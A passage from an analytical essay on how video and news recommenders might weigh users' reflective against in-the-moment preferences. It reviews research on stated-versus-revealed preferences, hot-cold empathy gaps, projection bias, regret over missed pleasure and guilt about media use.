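Lai and colleagues suggest two reasons for the result. Wanting help to meet a deadline sounds more professional than wanting to avoid hard thinking, and stressful emails come to mind more easily than laborious ones. Either would explain the result, and so would the third failure, since few people can have worked out when they want help with email before someone asked them to rank the reasons.

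The researchers then tested how well different weights predicted the choices. Weights based on the participants' rankings correctly predicted 57.7 percent, equal weights 58.9 percent, and weights based on the choices themselves 61.3 percent. These differences are small, and always guessing the more common answer would have been right 55.2 percent of the time. The researchers also seem to have derived the choice-based weights from the same 750 choices they used to test them, which would give those weights an advantage.

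They conclude that such systems should learn from behaviour instead of explicit surveys. But the "behaviour" they measured was choices between imaginary emails, which is also a kind of survey answer, since nobody sent anything or accepted a draft. The experiment shows that people's choices between concrete cases can differ from what their accounts of those choices would predict. A video platform could conclude that asking users to choose between two clips is safer than asking them to rank what matters to them in a clip.

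### Curating a feed for somebody else

If people adjust their answers to protect their image, a researcher might learn more by asking them about somebody else. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) built a study on this idea in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*. They recruited Americans aged 18 to 24 through a paid research platform and began with a two-part survey. Participants first had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. Some posts came from reliable or scientific sources, others from untrustworthy, conspiracist or highly partisan ones. Participants then saw eight new posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they would like in their ideal feed.

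Participants gave significantly more coins to the high-quality sources but had not engaged with them any more than with the others. Kim and colleagues counted a participant as having a gap if they engaged with a type of low-quality post but gave that type no more than one coin.

This test is easy to fail. With ten coins for eight posts, someone who spread them as evenly as possible would give most posts one coin. If they had also tapped on a partisan post during the minute of scrolling, they would count as having engaged with something they wanted to avoid. Of the 38 people who passed the other checks, 34 showed a gap.

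Kim and colleagues screened out the four people who showed no gap between their taps and their coins. They explained that earlier research had already established the gap and that they wanted to know how people make sense of it. The study therefore can't show how common such gaps are. It also leaves out the views of people without a gap, who might have said that they like partisan posts and see nothing wrong with that. After refusals, missed appointments and one exclusion for poor data, 20 people remained for the interviews.

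Each interview lasted about an hour on Zoom. Participants each chose one of three fictional people: a 24-year-old liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old "free thinker" or a 21-year-old conservative. They described an ideal feed for that person and the values that should guide it. Then, acting as the recommender's designer, they ranked 15 posts, removed any they thought unsuitable, and explained their decisions aloud. Finally, the interviewer showed them the same posts ranked by the engagement the posts had received on Facebook.

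The participants' feeds were less similar to the engagement feed than random orderings were. Reliable sources dominated the top places. Eleven participants mentioned trustworthiness or accuracy as a value, nine mentioned information or education, and only five mentioned entertainment. Most were more satisfied with their own feed than with the engagement feed, which one called a "war zone". Their feeds also mixed left-wing and right-wing content about as much as the engagement feed did, which counts against the worry that people given a choice will ask only for views they agree with.

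The argument for asking about an invented person is that participants don't have to discuss their own habits. They don't have to admit to liking conspiracy theories when the feed is for an 18-year-old free thinker. But they now have a different role to perform well, that of a responsible editor choosing what a young person ought to see, while a researcher listens and records. The interviewer's script also suggested values to discuss, including diversity, trustworthiness and educational value.

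Some of what the participants said sounds more like guidance than taste. One thought it "good" for the invented person to consider what most people think. Another left out a dark story because the person didn't need to deal with it. People commonly hold others to a better media diet than their own, and spending an hour curating for a stranger lets them do so. The design probably reduces bias from embarrassment about one's own tastes but introduces bias from wanting to be seen as a good guardian of someone else's.

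Kim and colleagues partly accept this. They write that they wanted judgements about what should guide a feed, not personal preferences, and that the invented people may have led participants to think differently than they would about their own feeds. The study is informative about what young adults believe a good news feed contains, but it is weak evidence of what they would want in their own feeds.

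They checked whether the two tasks agreed. The feed implied by a participant's coins resembled the feed they later curated more than it resembled the engagement feed. But a person who answers as an ideal citizen in the survey will probably do so again in the interview, so agreement between the two can't rule out aspiration bias. Prior makes a similar point about news surveys, in which people's answers were stable over time but reflected how much news they thought they watched rather than how much they actually watched.

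The comparison with the engagement feed was also lopsided. That feed ranked posts by their popularity with the whole public, without personalisation, and participants judged it against a feed they had just spent twenty minutes making. Two of the 20 participants made something close to the engagement feed because, when asked to act as designers, they reasoned as a social media company would and tried to keep people on the site. Two others wanted a trustworthy feed but couldn't tell which outlets were reliable, and ended up with attention-grabbing posts.

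The interviews may also have created some of the opinions that participants reported. One participant said the exercise made them realise that their feed wasn't always something they cared about or agreed with. Kim and colleagues welcome this as a lesson in how algorithms work, and it may well have been, but it also means that the participant didn't hold this view before the exercise.

To help settle the question about invented people, researchers could randomly assign participants to curate a feed for themselves or for a stranger, then let each participant spend a few weeks using a feed built to the rules they had chosen. If the feeds for strangers were more high-minded and people abandoned them sooner, asking participants to curate for a stranger would have contributed to the bias.

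### What better questions can repair

Survey designers have several partial answers to the objection. Indirect questions such as Prior's lists let people answer without revealing their own preference to the questioner. This is a serious drawback for a recommender, because the lists give only a total for the group and nothing about any member of it. A platform could still use them to calibrate direct questions. If 52 percent say they want news when asked directly and a list puts the figure at 40 percent, about 12 points of the stated demand are for show, and the platform can trust the direct answers less. The comparison can't identify demand from people who also deceive themselves.

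Comparing one person's ratings with each other removes another part of the error. A user might add a point to anything serious and take a point off anything frivolous. If his real ratings were 4 for a documentary about the Second World War, 3 for one about Rome, 4 for gossip about royalty and 2 for gossip about a reality show, he would report 5, 4, 3 and 1. His answers rank the two documentaries correctly, and also the two kinds of gossip. They are wrong only when documentaries are compared with gossip, as when he rates the Rome documentary above the royal gossip. The platform could safely use his answers to choose among documentaries, but it would need other evidence to decide how many documentaries to show.

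The platform can also check answers against what happens later. People who ask for more history should at least differ from people who don't in what they watch, how satisfied they say they are, or how long they stay. If their answers predict nothing, they are useless on any theory. But viewing data can't show whether someone who asks for history and then skips it misreported what they want or had a lapse, which is the dispute the survey was supposed to help resolve. In a fairer test, the platform would give a random half of those who asked for history much more of it, show them after a month what it had replaced, and ask whether they wanted to keep the change.

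A better reply is to question the word "bias", which implies that what the user would pick tonight is the truth and that her answer departs from it. Someone who practises the piano twice a week says something false if she claims to practise every day. But she may be sincere if she says she wants to practise every day, and practising less than that doesn't refute her. Prior's respondents were describing what they did, whereas a user who asks for more news is saying what she wants. If she means it, her answer is the reflective preference that reformers want recommenders to follow.

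Still, wanting to read the news is different from enjoying the thought of oneself as a news reader. Choices that require giving something up, like the time limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment, can help distinguish the two. For example, a platform could offer to replace celebrity clips with more news on weeknights, starting tomorrow. People who only like the idea of being news readers will tend to refuse. Some who accept will be wrong about how they will feel tomorrow, as people are with the serious films they save for later, but they will have answered honestly.

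### The questions most exposed

The objection is strongest against broad questions about the self. One answer to "Do you want to be someone who watches the news?" obviously makes the respondent look good, giving it requires no sacrifice, and many people have never considered the question, so all three failures can occur at once. "Do you want more news?" is only slightly less vulnerable.

Kim and colleagues propose sliders that would let users set how much they want a feed to reflect general values such as trustworthiness or diversity, but warn that these could nudge people toward the values the designers prefer. The email study suggests that users may also not know how much weight they give each factor. With a slider, they can at least see the resulting feed and move the slider back.

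Survey answers are most reliable when the question is narrow, such as whether a particular clip was worth watching or which of two similar clips was better. Users have less reason to make themselves look good, and they have just seen what they are judging. But an answer given seconds after a clip ends involves little reflection, so the most direct questions about what people want on reflection also get the least reliable answers.

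The timeline that Harald proposed at the fictional Gamaface would avoid some of this conflict. In the morning, a video platform could show a user a few clips she watched the night before and ask about each. She would have had time to reflect, and the record would make up for the kind of memory gaps that Prior's respondents had. She could still give a self-flattering answer about whether the gossip had been worth it, but the record would show that she had watched it.

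## Whether people can judge in a calm state what they will want in another

A user who looks back in the morning at the clips she watched last night has slept and eaten. She may have been exhausted, bored or lonely when she watched them, and she may feel that way again when she next opens the app. Even if she judges the clips honestly and after some thought, she is judging in one state what she will want in another.

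Psychologists call a state "hot" when feelings such as hunger, anger or fatigue are strong, and "cold" when the person is calm. The behavioural economist George Loewenstein argues that people in one state are bad at predicting what they will want in the other. He calls this the hot–cold empathy gap, because it resembles the difficulty of understanding someone else's feelings.

### A gap in both directions

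Hungry shoppers buy food that they won't want after dinner. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, call this a hot-to-cold gap, because people in an aroused state fail to appreciate what they will need when calm. Their example of the reverse, a cold-to-hot gap, is someone who announces after a huge dinner that he will skip breakfast, then wakes up hungry and eats his usual breakfast.

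The case for ranking by reflective preferences usually relies on the fact that people can lose sight, in the moment, of what they wanted when calm. At midnight the viewer forgets that she wanted to learn some history, so the platform should act on that earlier wish. But people can also misjudge, when calm, what they will want later, which is a reason to doubt the request for history itself. When she made it, she may have underrated how welcome something silly would be at the end of a bad day.

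Loewenstein says in Social Science Space's *George Loewenstein on Hot and Cold Affect* (2022) that people make their worst mistakes while calm, since they can't imagine how they would behave in a hot state. He adds that people don't seem to learn this, however often their moods change.

One experiment behind this view involved curiosity, which many headlines are written to arouse. Read and van Leeuwen describe how Loewenstein, Prelec and Shatto offered people either a chocolate bar or the answers to a general knowledge quiz. People who chose before attempting the quiz were much more likely to take the chocolate than people who were already curious about the answers. Sayette, Loewenstein and colleagues found something similar with smokers, according to the reference entry *Hot-cold empathy gap*. Smokers who were not craving a cigarette underestimated how much they would value smoking at a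 later session.

None of these people was choosing what to watch. The claim that a rested person also misjudges what she will want to watch when tired or lonely is an inference from hunger, craving and curiosity. The inference is plausible because the same pattern appears in many different states, but the size of the error for video is unknown.

### Projection bias

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, turn the idea into a formula. They argue that people usually know in which direction their tastes will change but underestimate by how much. A person's prediction therefore falls somewhere between her future tastes and her present ones:

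Predicted utility = (1 − α) × utility in the future state + α × utility in the present state

The number α lies between 0 and 1 and measures the strength of the bias. At 0 she predicts correctly, and at 1 she expects to feel exactly as she does now.

Suppose α is 0.6 and someone is choosing between a comedy and a documentary. The values in the first two rows are made up, and the formula gives those in the other two rows.

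| | Comedy | Documentary |
|---|---|---|
| Value when calm | 2 | 6 |
| Value when tired | 8 | 3 |
| Calm planner's prediction for a tired evening | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| Tired planner's prediction for a calm evening | 5.6 | 4.2 |

The calm planner knows that tiredness will make the comedy more attractive and the documentary less so. But she expects the comedy to rise only from 2 to 4.4, when it will rise to 8, so she chooses the documentary. That evening she gets 3 instead of 8. A tired person planning for a calm Sunday makes the opposite mistake, choosing the comedy and getting 2 instead of 6.

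The bias changes the choice only if it is strong enough. The calm planner chooses the wrong film only if α is above about 0.56, and the tired planner only if it is above about 0.44. With a weaker bias, both still mispredict how much they will enjoy each film, but they choose the right one.

Loewenstein and colleagues find the same pattern in changes that last for years. People who were not ill predicted that life on chronic dialysis would rate 0.39 on a scale from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (perfect health). Dialysis patients rated it 0.56. In another study, researchers brought such predictions closer to patients' own ratings by getting people to think more carefully about how patients adapt. Reflection can therefore reduce the bias if it is about how one's feelings will change, but asking a user what sort of person she wants to be doesn't prompt her to think about that.

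### Snacks chosen a week ahead

Read and van Leeuwen's snack experiment, which Sugden cited for its evidence about hungry people, also tested people who had just eaten. The 200 participants worked for banks, insurance companies, shops and other employers in Amsterdam, and chose among apples, bananas, chocolate bars, crisps and coated nuts. Half chose just after lunch and half in the late afternoon, when people were hungrier. The researchers told them at which of those two times the snack would arrive a week later. The table shows the share who chose an unhealthy snack.

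| | For a hungry time | For just after lunch |
|---|---|---|
| **Chosen while hungry** | 78% | 42% |
| **Chosen just after lunch** | 56% | 26% |

(The paper's count of participants implies 44 percent instead of 42.)

Participants who chose in the same state they would be in later provide a benchmark, because they could predict their appetite from how they already felt. When people chose for a time when they would be hungry, 78 percent of those who were already hungry wanted something unhealthy, compared with 56 percent of those who had just eaten, so the calm group fell 22 points short of the benchmark. When people chose for after lunch, 42 percent of those who were hungry wanted an unhealthy snack, compared with 26 percent of those who had eaten, so the hungry group exceeded the benchmark by 16 points.

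The two gaps Read and van Leeuwen report, 30 and 36 points, measure how far people adjusted their choices to the delivery time. The errors that remained were smaller, and similar enough in size to support the paper's conclusion that people find it about equally hard to predict in both directions.

Treating these percentages as utilities, which is a rough assumption, gives an α of about 0.4 for people who had eaten and 0.3 for hungry people. At those values, both planners in the film example would choose correctly. The snack experiment therefore supports the direction of the bias in the example but not its strength. A bias this weak would mislead a viewer only when two items were closer in value than those in the example.

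People partly adjust for a future state when they are told about it, which matters for how a platform words its questions. Among people who had just eaten, knowing that the snack would arrive when they would be hungry raised unhealthy choices from 26 to 56 percent, more than halfway to the benchmark of 78 percent. A user asked "Do you want more history?" can easily answer for whatever state she is in, because the question doesn't specify a time or situation. Asking "What would you like to see at eleven at night after a long shift?" at least prompts her to adjust.

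### People who knew what they would want

A week later, the researchers let participants choose again. About 70 of the 99 people who had picked fruit now took something unhealthy, but only about 5 of the 101 who had picked something unhealthy switched to fruit.

Read and van Leeuwen deny that this is strong evidence that calm people misjudge their future wants. Participants who were hungry when they chose a snack for a later time when they would also be hungry were, on average, exactly as hungry on both occasions, so they knew what they would want because they already wanted it. Yet most of the few who had picked fruit also switched. The researchers compare them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. Such smokers know how strong the craving is, but demand self-control of their future selves that they don't demand of themselves now.

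Economists explain such reversals by present bias, the extra weight people give to whatever is immediate. In the paper's example, a "virtue" yields 25 units of utility at first and 200 later, while a "vice" yields 100 each time. The person counts everything that isn't immediate at half its value.

| | Virtue | Vice |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing for now | 25 + 0.5 × 200 = **125** | 100 + 0.5 × 100 = **150** |
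| Choosing one period ahead | 0.5 × (25 + 200) = **112.5** | 0.5 × (100 + 100) = **100** |

She plans to choose the virtue and then takes the vice, although her tastes haven't changed and she predicted them perfectly. Before discounting, the virtue is worth 225 and the vice 200, so by that total her plan was right, whereas the plan in the film example was wrong. A platform would record the same behavior in both cases, a request for something serious followed by an evening of something light.

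The right response depends on which of the two explanations is true. If a user asked for documentaries because she misjudged how tired she would be, the platform would serve her better by relaxing the request late in the evening. If she foresaw the temptation and wanted help resisting it, relaxing the request would defeat its purpose.

A platform could ask a user what she wants it to show her on Friday and what she thinks she would choose if it showed her everything. If she asks for documentaries but expects to choose comedies, she knows about the conflict, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast because he knew the Sirens' song would change what he wanted. If she expects to choose documentaries and then chooses comedies, she has predicted wrongly. But even if she predicts her choice correctly, she may underestimate how much she would enjoy the comedy, so her case is less clear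 than that of Ulysses, whom the Sirens would have killed.

### Films for tonight and films for later

*Mixing virtue and vice* (Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman, 1999) studied such reversals with highbrow and lowbrow films. According to *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2009), people in that laboratory experiment who chose a film to watch immediately picked lowbrow ones more often than people who chose for later.

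Part of the difference may come from how many films people choose at once. The reference entry *Diversification bias* reports that people usually include more virtues, such as highbrow films, when they choose several items together. Someone picking films for three evenings may want one of them to be serious, whereas someone picking a film for tonight has to decide whether to watch a serious one tonight. People can also overestimate how much variety they will want, as they did in an earlier snack study that Read and van Leeuwen mention.

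A user who ticks ten interests on a settings page is also choosing a mix of topics, so she may want history to be one of the ten without wanting it on any particular evening when she is tired. If the platform shows her gossip on most nights and history on some, it may be giving her what she chose.

Milkman and colleagues looked for the reversal among customers of Quickflix, an Australian company that rented DVDs by post. For a flat monthly fee, subscribers could keep three films at a time for as long as they liked. They listed the films they wanted in order of preference, and the company sent the next film on the list whenever they returned one. The data covered 4,474 customers and 101,545 rentals over four months in 2006.

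The researchers asked 145 volunteers to rate how far films were "should" films, with long-term value, and "want" films, with short-term value. They used the ratings of 500 films to estimate a score for every film in the company's database from characteristics such as genre and age. *Kokoda Frontline*, a wartime documentary, scored as the strongest "should" film, while *Alien vs. Predator* had one of the lowest scores.

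The study had no record of whether customers played a disc, so it measured how long they kept it. The same customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline* about 17 percent, or roughly a day and a half, longer than *Alien vs. Predator*. These two films were the extremes, and most films differed much less.

Customers also returned two films in the opposite order from their ranking in 13.3 percent of cases when the film ranked first was the more serious, and in 11.3 percent when it was the less serious. Some customers must have watched the first film before the second arrived, which would hide part of the effect. Even so, the study only weakly supports the idea that people order serious films and then avoid them. When each customer was analyzed separately, only about 55 percent kept serious films longer, so a platform could learn little about a particular user from the average.

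Milkman and colleagues attribute the pattern to present bias, but they also consider that people may rarely be in the mood for a serious film and still value having one in the house for when they are. In that case, a customer who keeps a documentary for three weeks while watching comedies has not made a mistake on any of those evenings.

The researchers offer two pieces of evidence against this explanation. First, the more films a customer had rented, the less extra time they kept serious ones. They argue that experience should not have reduced this delay if it had been sensible. Second, they asked 121 people who had returned such a pair out of order to choose among three reasons. About 65 percent said the lighter film was simply more appealing when the time came, 31 percent said they were saving the serious film for the right mood, and 4 percent said they had kept the serious one because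 they liked it so much.

Both explanations had supporters in the survey, and the more common answer fits either kind of error. A customer might find a lighter film more appealing in the moment because she gave too much weight to immediate pleasure, or because she misjudged, when she ordered, what she would feel like watching.

Experience doesn't settle this either. A long-standing customer may have learned to stop putting off serious films, or to order them for weeks when she was likely to want them. Customers did not rent fewer serious films as they gained experience, but that is consistent with both explanations. Either one suggests that Loewenstein is too pessimistic in saying that people never learn, at least when the same choice comes up every week and an unopened envelope reminds them of the last one. A feed provides no such reminder, because a skipped clip disappears.

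Asking people afterwards which choice they regret has the same problem. Read and van Leeuwen note that people partly reconstruct their past desires from their present ones. A rested person remembering Thursday may underrate how tired she was, just as she would when predicting how tired she will be next Thursday. She may also regret having been too strict with herself. A useful record would include what she felt during the film, that night and some weeks later. Somebody would still have to decide how much each answer counts.

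### Costs that no single evening shows

Reformers can fairly reply that some harms build up too slowly for anyone to notice them on any one evening. Read and van Leeuwen point out that one chocolate bar may spoil dinner, but the threats to weight and heart come from eating them for years.

The film example can include such a loss. Suppose the tired viewer has thirty evenings before a trip to Rome, and a documentary series would make the trip worth 200 points more to her. Each evening, the comedy is worth 8 points and an episode is worth 3, so watching thirty comedies gains her 150 points over those evenings but loses her 200 on the trip. If every episode contributes equally, each adds nearly 7 points to the trip and is worth about 9.7 in all, more than the comedy. But she gets none of those 7 points until she is in Rome, and missing any one episode would make little difference.

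Someone choosing a film each evening can be right every time about which one she would enjoy more and still be wrong about what would be best over the month. She can see the mistake only by considering the evenings together, which she is more likely to do when calm. This advantage of calm judgement does not depend on whether a desire is first-order or second-order, or on the idea of a truer self. It also explains why someone might reasonably keep a rule that feels wrong on most of the nights when it applies.

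But calm people can misjudge habits too. Loewenstein and colleagues apply projection bias to habits and conclude that people underestimate how much a new habit will change their tastes. Their example is a stressed student who takes up smoking and plans to stop at graduation, but then becomes addicted and finds the craving stronger than expected. People judging calmly may therefore notice a habit's downsides but badly underestimate how hard it will be to stop.

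The reply also supports some requests better than others. By adding up evenings, the viewer can work out how much history she needs to watch before the trip, but not whether Tuesday or Thursday is the better night for it. She might sensibly ask for four episodes a week and choose the evenings later, when she knows how tired she is. The limits on phone use in Allcott and colleagues' experiment worked somewhat like this, since they capped total use but let people choose what to watch within the cap. The argument about cumulative effects does not support a platform putting history first every night.

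### Asking people while they scroll

If calm people misjudge what they will want in a feed, a platform could ask them while they are using it. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, built a browser extension that does this for YouTube Shorts. They did so mainly because people forget about settings pages and their wants change, but the design is also relevant to the empathy gap.

A Compass user creates a preference by typing a topic, such as science facts, and marking it "See More" or "Avoid". A language model expands the topic into a short list of what it covers. When a video might match, Compass prompts the user to confirm whether it does and revises the list based on her answer. If she dislikes a video, Compass may suggest a new preference based on it. It also periodically summarizes what she has been watching.

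Compass then removes videos that match "Avoid" preferences before the user sees them. If fewer than 6 percent of recent videos match a "See More" preference, it searches for such videos in a background tab, then watches and likes them so that YouTube will recommend more. If that doesn't work, it inserts matching videos directly into the feed. The recommender still learns from behaviour, but Compass now simulates some of that behaviour to fit what the user typed.

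Barua and colleagues tested Compass over ten days with 15 people, most of them aged 18 to 24. Eight used Compass, and the other seven used a version with a separate preferences page. That version adjusted the feed when they created a preference or pressed a button, but showed them no questions while they scrolled.

| | Compass | Separate page |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to existing preferences, per person | 11.5 | 0.14 |
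| Share of watched videos matching a "See More" preference | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on them | 58.7% | 21.0% |

Compass users also felt more in control of their feeds. They rated their scrolling as more purposeful and their time as better spent, but with so few people those two differences could easily be due to chance, as could the difference in how much "Avoid" content they saw.

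Compass users watched the science videos they asked for. Videos that matched their requests took up a somewhat larger share of their watch time than of the videos they watched, so users stayed with them a little longer on average than with the rest. This is encouraging for reformers because it is some evidence against the view that people only ask for things they like the idea of watching.

However, the better match doesn't show that reflecting more often improved the feed. Compass feeds matched users' preferences well from the start and didn't improve much afterwards, while the other group's feeds caught up by about 6 points a session without overtaking them. Barua and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to background simulations, which Compass ran about 21 times per person, compared with 6 in the other group. The software could have run these simulations using preferences that people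 had typed once, while calm.

Users swiped past 72 percent of the 506 prompts that appeared. They gave usable feedback on 16 percent, and were more willing to do so when Compass was unsure whether a video matched. When they made changes, they usually marked a video as a good or bad example of a topic and rarely rewrote what a preference meant.

Asking a user about the video on her screen while she scrolls does narrow the gap, because she doesn't have to predict what she will want in another state. Many participants also wrote preferences in response to what they had just seen or to events in their lives, which a weekend questionnaire would have missed.

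But a preference outlasts the moment when the user creates it. If one video game clip annoys her and she accepts the suggestion to avoid video games, Compass will keep hiding them after the annoyance has passed. A user scrolling at midnight can therefore fall into a hot-to-cold gap, the reverse of the Sunday planner's, by misjudging while annoyed what she will want when calm.

Loewenstein and colleagues describe a similar problem with purchases. People who have many chances to buy something they can't easily return tend to buy too often, because one day of unusual enthusiasm is enough. A viewer who could ban gossip on any of thirty evenings will likewise do it on the evening it disgusts her most. Because the ban hides gossip from her, she gets no reminder to reconsider it unless a summary or a new prompt brings it up. Compass was designed to ask about videos that might match an "Avoid" preference,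 but it never did during the study, probably because its threshold was too strict.

Asking people what they want while they are scrolling also loses some of the advantage of calm judgement. Barua and colleagues found that participants mostly wrote preferences about particular topics, even though the summaries were meant to draw attention to broader patterns. Participants seldom addressed the pace of the feed, its variety or compulsive use, where looking back calmly over several evenings would help most.

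The study did not compare tired users with rested ones. Its paid participants used a desktop computer in scheduled half-hour sessions, which may have had little in common with scrolling in bed. A direct test would ask the same people the same question on a calm morning and late at night, build a feed from each set of answers, and have them try both feeds in both states. If each feed did best in the state in which its answers were given, no single set of answers would be the right one to follow.

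A platform could let users make requests that depend on the situation, such as comedies after ten on weeknights, history at weekends, and no more than an hour of either. Users could type these conditions into the plain-language controls that Meta introduced in 2026, if the ranking software applied them. It is best for users to set the hour limit in advance, when they can think about their total viewing time, but they can wait until a tired evening to choose what to watch that night.

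## Whether reflection undervalues rest and pleasure

A user can know how tired she will be at ten o'clock and how much she would enjoy an hour of gossip, and still ask for history because enjoyment seems a poor reason for a request. She has predicted her feelings correctly, so her mistake, if it is one, is giving them too little weight rather than projection bias. If most people do this when they stop to think, their answers will favour whatever sounds worthy or is easy to justify. Randy's complaint that people don't want to live like saints would apply to a feed built on those answers.

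### Regret over missed pleasure

Kivetz and Keinan (2006) argue in *Repenting Hyperopia* that people who keep choosing duty over pleasure come to regret it. They call this excessive farsightedness hyperopia. They say that guilt about an indulgence fades, while the feeling of having missed out lasts or grows. Skipping one party for work looks harmless because there will be other parties, and people notice only later how many they have skipped.

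The working paper for that article, Keinan and Kivetz's *Repenting Hyperopia*, describes an experiment with 31 airline passengers and 32 park visitors. Each recalled a choice between work and pleasure from either the past week or at least five years earlier. The researchers randomly assigned some to recall choosing work and others to recall choosing pleasure. Participants then rated their present feelings from 1 to 7.

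| | Last week | At least five years ago |
|---|---|---|
| Regret at choosing work | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeling of missing out | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| Regret at choosing pleasure | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Guilt | 3.4 | 1.7 |

For last week's choices, the two kinds of regret were about equal. For the older choices, people regretted work more, though even 3.4 is below the middle of the scale. Memory may explain part of the difference. Few people remember an ordinary evening of overtime from five years ago, but they may well remember one that made them miss a friend's wedding.

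A second study largely avoids this problem, because every student has a winter break to look back on. A week after the break, 69 students considered either that break or the previous year's. They rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, with three statements such as "I should have traveled more" and three such as "I should have studied more". Average agreement with the first set was 0.5 points lower than with the second for the recent break, but 0.7 points higher for the previous year's. Students regretted too little work more when considering the recent break, and too little fun more when considering the earlier one.

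Keinan and Kivetz also asked 24 alumni about their college breaks 40 years earlier, and they too tended to regret missed pleasure. But the researchers recruited them at a reunion, so the sample would not have included anyone who failed to graduate for lack of studying.

*The Temporal Pattern to the Experience of Regret* (Gilovich and Medvec, 1994) had found that actions cause more pain at first but that people regret inactions more in the long run. This is a rival explanation for growing regret about not travelling, but it doesn't explain why students' regret about not studying, which is also an inaction, lessened over time.

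Keinan and Kivetz (2008), in *Remedying Hyperopia*, then tested whether thinking about distant regret changes what people choose. They offered 122 students a lottery ticket for either a $30 drugstore voucher or a year's subscription to a nightlife magazine. Among students who first predicted which choice they would regret more in ten years, 68 percent picked the magazine, compared with 34 percent of those who predicted their regret for the next day, 38 percent of those whose question gave no date, and 40 percent of those who made no prediction.

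The question that doesn't specify a time matters most for platforms. Students who answered it expected about as much guilt as those thinking about tomorrow, and chose much the same prizes. If a platform asks "Will you regret watching this?", users will probably also answer according to how they expect to feel tomorrow.

The experiment doesn't show that the magazine was the better choice, since nobody checked whether the winners were glad of it. Thirty dollars also seems trivial ten years later. When the students imagined looking back from that distance, they mostly stopped worrying about seeming frivolous. Expected guilt about the magazine fell from 3.2 for tomorrow to 1.8 for ten years ahead, while expected feelings of missing out barely changed, from 2.8 to 3.0.

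The pleasures in these studies also differ from those of a feed. When students explained their predictions for ten years ahead, 48 percent used words about memories or enjoying life, compared with 6 percent of those thinking about tomorrow. People remember trips and concerts, but it is hard to imagine someone in 2036 wishing she had watched more gossip clips. She might well wish she had gone out instead of watching either gossip or history. The finding about guilt applies more readily to feeds, since an hour of gossip that bothers her on Friday morning probably won't bother her in five years.

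### Duties and ideals

People's lasting regrets are not always about missing out on pleasure. *The ideal road not taken* (Davidai and Gilovich, 2018) reports six studies in which people's most enduring regrets more often concerned a failure to live up to their ideal self, the person they hope to be, than their "ought" self, the person they feel obliged to be. Someone who meant to write a novel but watched television instead may regret those evenings for decades, even though television was the pleasant option.

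This result and the hyperopia studies can both be right because they sort choices differently. Kivetz and Keinan ask whether a person chose the pleasant option or the virtuous one, while Davidai and Gilovich ask which standard the person fell short of. A cancelled trip to Rome may be both a missed pleasure and a failure to become the traveller someone had hoped to be, so both findings predict lasting regret. Someone who doesn't finish a history course should find that her regret fades if she signed up because educated adults are supposed to know about Rome, but lasts if knowing about Rome was one of the things she most wanted from life.

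A platform can't tell from a request for "more history" which of these is true. Harald's metric at Gamaface is at least based on asking users about their ideal selves. Facebook asks whether a post was worth a user's time without specifying a standard, and she may well answer by thinking about her duties.

Even so, lasting regrets leave out some things that mattered. Davidai and Gilovich found that people are quicker to take steps to cope with failures of duty. A student who feels guilty about missing an exam may resit it a month later and have no regrets about it at sixty, but the exam still mattered, and her guilt was useful because it made her act. According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, Davidai and Gilovich warn against treating their findings as a general rule for living. Someone who cares most about her obligations would do well to think twice before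 seizing the day, while someone guided by her ideals might be happier not looking back.

### Reasons that are easy to give

Reflection can also distort a choice even when guilt plays no part. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) showed five posters to 43 women at the University of Virginia. Two showed paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, including one of a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break". About half the women first wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the rest wrote about their studies and career plans. Each woman then chose a poster to take home, unobserved.

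Of the 21 women who had not given reasons, 20 took a painting. Of the 22 who had given reasons, 14 took a painting and eight took a humorous poster. The researchers phoned the women an average of 25 days later to ask, among other things, how much they liked their poster, whether they had hung it up and what they would sell it for. On a standardised scale that combined the answers, women who had given reasons averaged −0.26 and the others 0.26.

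Wilson and colleagues think the appeal of the paintings was hard to put into words. The women who gave reasons listed about two for liking each humorous poster and one for disliking it. For each painting, they listed an average of 1.6 reasons for liking it and 1.2 for disliking it. They then adopted the opinion their reasons implied, and their original taste returned after a few weeks.

In this experiment, reflection moved people away from the respectable choice and towards the cats. That counts against the claim that reflection always favours worthy choices, but it supports the broader worry that reflection favours choices people can justify. With videos, the worthy choice may often be the easier one to justify. "I learned how Rome fell" is an easy reason to give, while it is harder to say what was good about half an hour of gossip. Facebook's new open-ended questions about what users liked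 or disliked encourage this kind of analysis.

Two earlier studies in *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) compared students' preferences with expert opinion. In the first, 49 students rated strawberry jams, and those who analysed their reasons agreed less with expert tasters. In the second, 243 students considered which college courses to take, and both analysing reasons and rating every feature of every course moved their choices further from expert opinion. Agreement with experts is a weaker measure, because a student who enjoys a jam that the experts dislike hasn't made a mistake. The poster experiment is more relevant to feeds because it asked people whether they were happy with what they had chosen.

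The study was also small, and all its participants were women at one university. The researchers reached only six of the eight women who had given reasons and taken a humorous poster, too few to show that switching to one caused the dissatisfaction. Women who gave reasons but still took a painting were somewhat less satisfied too. The drop in satisfaction was largest among women who had taken few art courses. Wilson and colleagues stress that they are not attacking introspection in general, and they cite evidence that people who attend to their feelings without explaining them don't change their attitudes in this way. A platform might therefore learn more by asking how a clip made someone feel than by asking why they liked it.

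### Guilt and recovery

Feelings are an imperfect guide too, because people can feel guilty about resting. Reinecke and Meier (2020) explain in *Guilt and media use* that guilt arises when an action doesn't fit a person's own standards. Guilt is evidence that a person holds a standard, but the standard may be a bad one, or she may have absorbed it without examining it.

*The Guilty Couch Potato* (Reinecke, Hartmann and Eden, 2014) surveyed 471 people online about the media they used after work or school. People who felt more drained were more likely to regard their television or video games as procrastination. Those who did felt guiltier, and guiltier people reported less recovery. Guilt may therefore have made media use less restful for the people who most needed rest.

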